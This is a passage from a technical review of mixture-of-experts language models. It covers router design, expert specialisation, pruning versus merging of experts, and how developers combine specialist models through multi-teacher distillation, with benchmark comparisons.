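Mixing the weights recovered some variety without a measurable loss of accuracy, much as averaging checkpoints did for Dang and colleagues. Using the earlier model recovered more variety, but it was much less accurate. Both methods require a checkpoint saved before the strategies became rare.

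Retraining on varied solutions may work when no such checkpoint exists. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on number puzzles with one to eight worked solutions each. With one solution per puzzle, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new puzzles; with eight, it found 76.6%. The same model trained by reinforcement learning found only 26.8%, though it was more accurate on a single attempt than a fine-tuned model that found 70.9%. Varied examples can therefore teach a wide range of solutions, but the fine-tuning started from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show how well they restore that range after reinforcement learning has narrowed it.

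## Measurements inside mixture-of-experts models

Counting a model's solutions shows which strategies it uses, but it doesn't show whether separate parts of the network produce them. Mixture-of-experts models seem a natural place to look for such parts, because researchers can record which experts process each token. They can also remove or merge experts, as developers do to save memory, and see what the model loses.

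### How a router chooses experts

Inside a language model, a long list of numbers called the hidden state represents each token in its context. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies this list by a matrix to get one score per expert. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the word "triangle" gets scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The layer then takes three steps:

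1. It selects experts 1 and 2, which have the highest scores.
2. It turns their scores into weights that add up to one: e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27.
3. It runs both experts on the hidden state, multiplies their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27, and adds the results.

Experts 3 and 4 do nothing for this token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in several of the experiments below, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each. Each token passes through eight experts per layer, or 384 in total.

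Training on a token changes only the experts that processed it. If expert 1 happens to be slightly better at first, training raises its score, so it gets more tokens and improves further. Expert 4 gets few tokens and hardly improves, so it becomes an even worse choice. Without a correction, a few experts can end up processing almost all the tokens.

Developers usually add a penalty for using experts unevenly. One version is the KL divergence between the experts' average shares of the routing and equal shares. If four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.64 bits, while equal shares give a penalty of zero. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) used this penalty in one small image classifier. In another, they used related penalties and added random noise to the routing scores. Both classifiers kept using all eight experts.

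In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) tried three strengths of the penalty while training models further on Hebrew and English text. With no penalty, routing stayed close to its original pattern and adapted poorly to Hebrew. At 0.02, a common default, the training loss spiked and recovered slowly, while at 0.002 it fell smoothly.

### Three ways to lose expert diversity

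Papers use "collapse" for several different failures. In this example, half the tokens come from algebra and half from geometry:

| | Experts used for algebra | Experts used for geometry | What the experts compute | Usage entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working specialisation | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | Different things | 2 bits |
| Unused experts | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Different things | 1 bit |
| Router that does not discriminate | All four equally | All four equally | Different things | 2 bits |
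| Near-identical experts | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | Almost the same thing | 2 bits |

Usage entropy, the entropy of the experts' shares of the tokens, reveals only unused experts, and the balancing penalty responds only to that failure. Researchers have to compare a router's choices on different inputs to find out whether it discriminates between them, and compare what the experts compute to find duplicates.

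Load balancing may even stop a router from distinguishing between topics. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in a simplified model that the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. If a small batch contains only geometry, the router may be pushed to ignore the topic. They suggest this could explain why models balanced within small batches have used experts in the same way on every topic.

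Experts can also learn similar functions when the router works properly, for example because they started from similar weights. In *GaP-MoE*, Jeong and Kim (2026) try to make the experts differ. For each token, their method picks one of the selected experts as a leader and removes from the others' updates any direction that overlaps with the leader's recent updates. The gains were small. Average scores on eight language tasks rose from 81.96 to 82.06, and in a small model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 78.8 to 76.5.

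### Whether experts specialise by domain

In the image classifiers that Rokah and colleagues trained, most experts worked mainly on one or two of the ten classes, and one or two experts contributed to a wider range of classes. In large language models, texts from different domains also tend to activate different experts.

Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from the hidden states, not from the routing mechanism. For a router with matrix P and two hidden states h₁ and h₂,

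‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores. Texts from different domains usually have different hidden states, so they usually use different experts. But very different hidden states can also get similar scores. This argument explains where specialisation comes from, but it doesn't show that specialisation is absent.

A second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts correspond to subjects. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models and examined which experts processed them. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the processing. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models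 overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Repeated solutions by one model to one problem overlapped much more.

The problem alone therefore does not determine which experts are active. But two models may solve the same problem with different methods as well as different wording, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of method and wording, so it doesn't show whether some experts are associated with particular methods.

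Records of which experts are active during the prompt alone can be misleading too. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. The activation patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers hardly affected how well the model predicted prompts, but made it considerably worse at predicting generated answers.

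### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at neurons, the small units inside each expert. They calculate a neuron's importance for a domain as

I = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

where the sum runs over the domain's tokens, p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activity, and w is the list of weights through which it affects the expert's output.

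They selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer for nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Across six models, the selections from two samples of the same group overlapped by 58% to 74%. Selections from different groups overlapped by 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% by chance.

The specialised neurons were spread unevenly across experts that also served other domains. For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected only for that domain. The router also tended to use these experts more for that domain. Routing can therefore vary by domain even though no expert is exclusive to one. *RouterInterp* (2026) similarly argues that each expert covers a scattered set of narrow topics.

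These neurons may not correspond to ways of reasoning, because they depend on the form of a text as well as its subject. On similar content, the selections for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% within one format. The study also treated mathematics as a single domain, so its results cannot show whether the neurons differ between algebra and geometry. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) explains that specialisation is hard to measure on ordinary text, partly because nobody knows in advance how the experts should divide it.

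### What further training changes

Zhou and colleagues also ranked neurons and whole experts by importance at successive saved stages of training. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking did not change:

| | Neurons | Whole experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, between pretraining checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OpenMoE, between pretraining checkpoints | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OLMoE, base model to fine-tuning on examples | 0.97 | 0.99 |
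| Instella, base model to fine-tuning on examples | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| OLMoE and Instella, later stages | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

During pretraining, neurons inside the experts kept changing in importance even when the ranking of the experts was fairly stable. Neuron importance had a correlation of only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE between the first and last pretraining checkpoints. Later stages, such as training on human preferences, changed very little, except for fine-tuning on examples, which at least in Instella changed the neuron ranking more than either of the two preceding transitions. The checkpoints are not evenly spaced, so the figures cover different amounts of training.

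A model's range of reasoning can change even when the ranking of its neurons by importance is stable. A model can stop choosing a method's opening, as in Zhou and Li's number puzzles, while the same neurons remain important on a fixed set of texts.

Bar Joseph and colleagues found larger changes when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Before this, both models sent Hebrew tokens to only a few experts in their last layers, a pattern largely absent for English. To measure specialisation, they compared each expert's average routing probability in the two languages:

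(Hebrew − English) / (Hebrew + English)

They counted an expert as specific to a language if the result was beyond 0.1 in either direction:

| | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after continued pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, before | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after continued pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Nemotron, after fine-tuning alone | 2 | 3 | 123 |

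Training spread Hebrew tokens across more experts, but it also made fewer experts specific to one language. More even use of experts can therefore come with less specialisation. The counts are doubtful, because the researchers averaged the results for experts with the same number across all layers. Expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 5 in the next, so strong but opposing preferences can cancel out in the average.

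For Hebrew, fine-tuning alone also repaired the narrow routing in Nemotron's last layers, although continued pretraining spread the tokens more widely across experts. In a similar comparison for Japanese, fine-tuning alone left most of the imbalance in the deepest layers. Fine-tuning alone can therefore work, but continued pretraining has worked more reliably.

Guiding the router during pretraining can make routing more stable. In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast series of numbers, such as a shop's daily sales. A small separate network estimates how predictable, seasonal, trending and sparse each series is. Each property has its own group of experts, and a KL penalty pushes the router toward the groups that match the estimates.

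The researchers fine-tuned the models on retail sales data and measured the share of tokens whose top-ranked expert was the same as at the start. This share fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 in a standard mixture of experts and from about 0.90 to 0.84 in a model that had guidance only during pretraining. It stayed high in a model with guidance throughout. Fine-tuning also changes the experts' weights, so the same expert can process a token differently than before.

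### Why merging experts can lose more than removing them

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory. Developers can save memory by deleting experts (pruning) or by merging several into one.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, explain what merging can lose. Suppose the router gives weights g₁ and g₂ to two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂, and let r = g₁/(g₁ + g₂) be the first expert's share. Their joint contribution is

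(g₁ + g₂) · [r f₁ + (1 − r) f₂]

The router can change r for every token. Earlier merging methods replace the pair with one expert and add up the two weights, which fixes the mix at some constant α. Even with the best α, the expected squared error is approximately

average of (g₁ + g₂)² × variance of r × average of ‖f₁ − f₂‖²

Merging therefore does the most harm when the experts differ and the router varies their shares. The derivation assumes that averaging two experts' weights is the same as averaging their outputs, which is only roughly true.

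For instance, suppose two experts always output +1 and −1, and the router gives the first a share of 0.9 on algebra and 0.1 on geometry. The layer outputs +0.8 for algebra and −0.8 for geometry. If both subjects are equally common, the best merged expert outputs 0 for both, with an average squared error of 0.64. If the router had always given both experts equal shares, the merged expert would have matched the layer's output exactly.

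In this tiny layer, deleting the second expert would give an even larger average error, 1.64. Pruning does better in layers where each token uses many experts with small weights. Deleting one expert then affects only the tokens that would have used it, and the router still controls the remaining experts separately. The REAP method deletes the experts with the lowest average g‖f‖ over only the tokens that use them, so an expert that is rarely active but important when active can survive.

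Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by this method and by two merging methods:

| | Original | REAP (pruning) | M-SMoE (merging) | HC-SMoE (merging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.8% | 54.1% | 39.7% | 36.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| Multiple choice | 72.1% | 50.3% | 45.1% | 54.2% |

Pruning experts worked better than merging them when the model had to write its answer, but one merging method did best on multiple choice. Choosing among given options may require only a rough average of what the experts compute.

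The sample of text used to score the experts also matters. When Lasby and colleagues scored them on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. A model can therefore lose an ability just because the sample contained few examples that used it.

### A merging method that keeps the router's weights separate

*REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) merges experts without adding up the router's weights, so the error formula does not directly apply. It uses REAP's scores to choose which experts to keep, then averages similar experts into them. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 scored 69.8 on writing, mathematics and code benchmarks with REAM and 68.6 with REAP.

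Both figures are the best of ten results from different mixtures of sample text. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) point out in *Prune, Don't Merge* that the averages over all ten are 63.8 for REAM and 64.0 for REAP. They tested both methods on two models, using five tasks from a web-hosting company. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 kept 93.6% of its original score on the two writing tasks under REAP and 62.5% under REAM.

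Most of the lost score on one of these tasks, writing marketing emails, came from broken formats, such as invalid data files or layouts too wide for a phone. The other task was to describe web addresses in various languages and translate a set opening phrase. The original Qwen3 left the phrase in English in 3.3% of its non-English answers, the pruned model in 11.5% and the merged model in 39.6%. A benchmark that checks only the content of an answer could miss these errors.

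The advantage of pruning is smaller in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), where removing a quarter of the experts lowered scores by 5.31 points out of 100 with REAP and 6.05 with REAM. Rasymas and Kvedaras had to adapt REAM's code to their models, which could have affected its results.

The evidence on variety is even weaker. Lasby and colleagues found that merged models repeated word sequences more than the pruned model did, but Rasymas and Kvedaras found no such difference after they excluded answers stuck in a loop. Neither group counted methods of reasoning in its comparison.

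Some methods combine deleting experts with merging them. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a compressed model to match the original's next-token probabilities under forward KL. The training determines whether each surplus expert is deleted, merged into others, or deleted with its routing weight passed to a remaining expert. This method gave the best average accuracy on each of four models, but only on multiple-choice tests, where merging had already done relatively well.

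Whole experts may also be the wrong unit to remove or merge. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* reports that experts often conflict at the level of individual neurons, so its method splits each deleted expert into segments and adds each segment to the remaining expert that suits it best. Zhou and colleagues prune individual neurons instead. On GLM-4.7-Flash, keeping 75% of the neurons gave an average score of 71.9, compared with 69.0 for keeping 75% of the experts with REAP. With half of Qwen3 removed, REAP scored higher, at 60.8 compared with 52.7 for the better neuron method.

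### Moving to a model without experts

A dense model has no router and uses all its parameters for every token. For a narrow task, a developer can get close to a dense model by pruning experts from a mixture-of-experts model. Lasby and colleagues cite earlier work that gradually deleted experts during fine-tuning until only one remained, while preserving quality on the task.

Distillation is the more general method. It does not pass on the router's choices, so a dense teacher and a mixture-of-experts teacher would train the same student if they assigned the same probabilities to every token. Distillation also avoids the limit on merging, because a dense student can learn to produce +0.8 for algebra and −0.8 for geometry.

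DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the Qwen and Llama students distilled from it are dense. Yue and colleagues found higher coverage in one of these students than in its base model, and Kim and colleagues found self-questioning in another, so reasoning habits can evidently pass to a network without experts. Neither experiment included a dense teacher of similar ability, so neither shows whether R1's experts helped produce those habits.

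### What experts imply about reasoning

An expert in a language model does a much smaller job than a debater or a specialist model. A 1,000-token solution by Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 384,000 separate expert computations, and no single expert handles the whole argument. The choice between algebra and geometry can be represented in the hidden states and the text already written. Dense models have both of these, so they could also use several methods. A model with varied, evenly used experts could still solve every problem by algebra.

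Losing experts may still remove a method if that method depends on them more than others do. To test this, researchers could collect many solutions to the same problems from one model and sort them by approach, as Lee and colleagues did. They could then check whether solutions by different methods differ more in which experts they use than reworded versions of the same solution do. If so, they could disable the experts most associated with one method, such as geometry, and compare the effect with that of disabling equally active experts chosen at random. A drop in geometric solutions alone would show that those experts support a particular way of reasoning, while an equal drop in every method would point to a more general role.

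## What developers report about released models

Released models are much larger than most of the models in these experiments, and what outsiders know about their training comes mainly from the developers. Technical reports on six models describe the same last stage, in which multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) combines specialist models into one. The developers are DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Kuaishou in China, Upstage and Motif Technologies in South Korea, and Reflection in the United States. These six are not a random sample of released models.

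### How DeepSeek and Xiaomi combined their specialists

DeepSeek trained each specialist first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. Besides specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, it trained some under different length penalties, to produce a quick mode and two modes that reason at length. More than ten teachers then taught one student. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as

L = Σ wᵢ KL(p‖qᵢ)

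where p is the student, qᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. Taken literally, the formula has every specialist grade every response, and the best student would be the geometric mean of them all. DeepSeek probably did something simpler. Its developers describe the student as learning from the specialist relevant to each task, and they sort training samples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time. This implies one teacher per sample, although they don't state the rule. They set the weights by each specialist's "relative importance" but give no values. The values could matter a great deal, since a different weighting of the domains cost the student of Liang and colleagues about 30 percentage points of recovery.

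The reasoning modes stayed distinct in the finished model. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.7% in the quick mode and 94.0% and 95.2% in the other two. The developers also allowed much longer responses in those two modes, which explains part of the gap. Still, one set of weights can evidently hold very different behaviours when the response format determines which is used. The scores give little evidence about whether the model keeps several methods within one mode.

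*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. Its teachers covered search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, and each prompt went to the teacher for its domain. A teacher could also be the student's own earlier version. By default, Xiaomi combined distillation with a reward for the outcome, so the training signal for each token was

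log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × A

where A is positive for responses that score better than expected, and α sets how much this counts. A student trained this way can learn something its teachers did not know, so a score above the teacher's is not necessarily a result of distillation.

### The case against merging and joint training

DeepSeek trained its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains, but has since replaced that stage entirely with distillation. Its developers say this avoided the performance losses that often come with mixed training or weight merging. Xiaomi's developers describe a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill damages another. They also say that separate teachers are easier to replace, and that the finished student can become the starting point for a new round of specialists.

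*Motif 3* gives a more practical reason for not training one policy on every reward. Motif Technologies had 13 kinds of automatically graded task. Software could check many mathematics answers directly, while a terminal task could take an hour and 100 rounds of interaction. Some rewards also varied more than others, and mixing them would have made it harder to tell separate failures apart. The company therefore grouped the tasks into six reinforcement-learning runs, and trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, on examples.

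These are plausible reasons, but the developers offer little evidence that merging would have done worse. Xiaomi compared its full method with reinforcement learning and with distillation without the outcome reward, on one mathematics and one coding benchmark, but did not include a merged model. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) claims that distilling its coding model from five specialists avoided the "severe cross-domain degradation" of merging, but it doesn't provide a comparison either.

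Controlled experiments support the claim only for some specialists. Merging alone recovered less than half of the specialists' gain in Liang and colleagues' experiments, but nearly all of it on one of Xie and colleagues' models. DeepSeek trained its specialists in a way that Liang and colleagues associate with poor merging, so its developers may well have been right about their own specialists.

Developers still merge models that are close together. Upstage averaged four checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining Solar Open 2, after performance had slipped. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the merged model scored higher than any single checkpoint on an average of more than 50 measures. This agrees with the experiments on averaging checkpoints from one training run.

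### What MiMo-V2-Flash gained and lost

Xiaomi is the only one of the six developers to publish scores for the student before distillation, the best teacher and the student afterwards. On seven of the twelve tests, the best teacher was a separate model. The last column applies the recovery rate to each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Share of teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
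| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom only | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

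The student recovered 91% of the teachers' average gain, but it lost more than two thirds of the gain in web search, where it finished 6.3 points behind its teacher. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain, which the web search result contradicts. Some of the student's wins are also tiny. Its 0.2-point lead on AIME 2025 is worth much less than one of the test's 30 problems.

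The web-search teacher was the only one of the seven trained on examples rather than with reinforcement learning. This matches the phone experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which specialists trained on examples were also harder to copy. The match is only suggestive, because web search is also a different kind of task from the other six.

On the remaining five tests, no specialist beat the student's own starting version. Distillation raised the student's score by 4.1 points on difficult chat prompts and changed it by less than a point on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, perhaps because training in other domains changed weights that its writing relied on. The creative writing test measures how much a judge likes each answer, not how much the answers differ, so the lower score doesn't show whether the writing became less varied.

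### Where the recipes differ

Five of the models show how much the details of MOPD vary:

| Model | Specialists | Teacher for each response | Next-token probabilities compared | Reward for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Apparently one | All tokens | None described |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Number not given | One, set by domain | Sampled token only | Yes |
| Motif 3 | Seven | One, set by domain | Sampled token only | No |
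| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | One, set by domain | All tokens | No |
| Beam | Two | One, sometimes drawn at random | All tokens | No |

DeepSeek's developers say that comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for only the sampled token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. Motif Technologies used that method, although its software could compare all tokens. The choice also affects rare ways of solving a problem. If the student never samples an opening such as "Draw a circle", a sampled-token loss never directly compares the two models' probabilities for it. A loss over all tokens does, though reverse KL gives that comparison little weight.

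Upstage deliberately left out the outcome reward. It argues that the specialists had already learned from such rewards, and that without one the student needs to write only one response per prompt, so training can include many more prompts. It accepts that this makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers. However, Reflection also used no outcome reward for its model Beam, and the student beat the best listed teacher on 11 of 15 benchmarks.

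Kuaishou's developers warn that on long tasks, a student's text can reach situations absent from the teacher's training, where the teacher's grades become unreliable and entropy can collapse. They therefore start by training the student to imitate the specialists' solutions. During distillation, they give less weight to tokens where the student's and teacher's most likely continuations barely overlap, and they ignore the rest of a response if the overlap stays low. This probably makes training more stable, but it could also discard the places where a specialist would have used a different method, because overlap can be low there as well as where the teacher's grades are unreliable.

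### Two teachers for the same prompt

Beam is the most informative case for whether different policies survive, because some of its prompts had two teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one specialist for reasoning and agent tasks and another for conversation, helpfulness and safety. The agent specialist graded all responses on mathematics, code and search, and the conversation specialist graded all those on conversation and safety. For instruction following and long documents, each response was equally likely to go to either teacher. For some tool-use tasks, the split was 60 to 40 in favour of the agent specialist.

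When the teacher is chosen at random, the ideal student on these prompts is still a weighted geometric mean of the two teachers. Suppose that on one of those tool-use tasks, the agent specialist calls a tool immediately with probability 0.9 and the conversation specialist with probability 0.2, and that both otherwise ask the user a question. If the agent specialist is chosen 60% of the time, the ideal student calls the tool immediately 68% of the time, so both habits would survive on the same prompt, but not in either specialist's original proportions.

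Reflection's scores don't show whether this happened, but the student did not end up halfway between its teachers. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the agent specialist scored 66.3, the conversation specialist 78.0 and the student 78.7. The student's largest shortfall was on a software-engineering test, where it scored 40.2 and its teacher scored 43.4. Before distillation, Reflection had fine-tuned the student on both specialists' training data and on solutions they had written, but the fine-tuned student did not match them. This agrees with Liang and colleagues but not with Xie and colleagues, who found fine-tuning about as good as MOPD. Reflection gives no scores for the fine-tuned student, so how far it fell short is unknown.

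Reflection also tested for what it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of performance. This is more encouraging than the results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, whose students fell well short of the best teacher on tasks that combined skills. However, models sometimes did not respond to small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the teacher specialised in conversation.

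Of the six developers, Reflection comes closest to observing two policies inside one student. The agent specialist's habits seem to have been stronger, at least on these prompts. The result also shows that surviving differences are not always useful, because a user who asks for a different format wants the model to combine its skills rather than choose between two sets of habits. Reflection publishes no figures for the test, so readers can't tell how often either set prevailed.

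### Benchmark scores and missing measures of variety

In their accounts of consolidation, none of the six developers reports coverage, the number of reasoning methods or disagreement between specialists before and after distillation. DeepSeek reports a pass@8 score on 200 formal mathematics problems, but compares it with other companies' systems. Upstage writes that "entropy contracts without collapsing" during distillation, but gives no numbers. The fall in entropy agrees with Zucchet and Linderman's results for reverse KL. Upstage welcomes the way reverse KL concentrates the student on the teacher's most confident continuations, because its goal is to transfer ability.

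Some developers' measurements of variety cover the training process rather than the finished model's answers. Upstage used a diversity score to choose varied prompts for training its model to build web pages and games. Motif Technologies compared the average outputs of its model's experts during pretraining, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two experts had become redundant. It then froze the router throughout specialist training and distillation.

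Benchmark averages can show that a student is competent in each specialist's domain, but the published scores have weaknesses even for that purpose. Developers choose which scores to publish, and some use test scores to choose between versions of a model. Reflection, for example, used a combined score from public and internal benchmarks as a target while developing its conversation specialist, so high results on those tests partly result from selection. Without a comparison model that had the same further training but no distillation, readers also cannot separate the effect of consolidation from that of more data and computation. Xiaomi's before-and-after scores come closest, but its student learned from teachers and outcome rewards together. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the developers have not released all the training prompts and specialists.

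### Why different companies' models resemble each other

Researchers can study a released model's answers without knowing how developers trained it. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected real users' open-ended questions, which have many reasonable answers. They found that individual models tended to repeat themselves and that different models often gave very similar answers. However, d'Aliberti and colleagues recovered more solutions from two models together than from either alone, so similar models are not necessarily interchangeable.

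Jiang and colleagues observed the similarity between different companies' models before Xiaomi presented MOPD as a new method in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash. The timing therefore doesn't fit this form of consolidation, though earlier forms of distillation could have contributed. MOPD also pulls a student towards its own developer's specialists, which could make one model more repetitive but gives no direct reason for two companies' models to converge unless their specialists were already alike.

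Shared training data is another possible cause. Motif Technologies took about 70% of its model's pretraining text from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection and most of its fine-tuning examples from related datasets. Any other developer that uses the collection trains its model on many of the same documents. Upstage's pretraining mixture was 60% synthetic text, and if several companies generate such text with similar models, the models trained on it may learn similar habits.

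Human preferences could have the same effect. When Reflection asked people to rate answers on nine qualities, a single factor accounted for most of the variation and correlated at 0.95 with their overall preference. If other companies' raters share that taste, training towards it would push their models in the same direction, whether or not any of the companies had distilled specialists.
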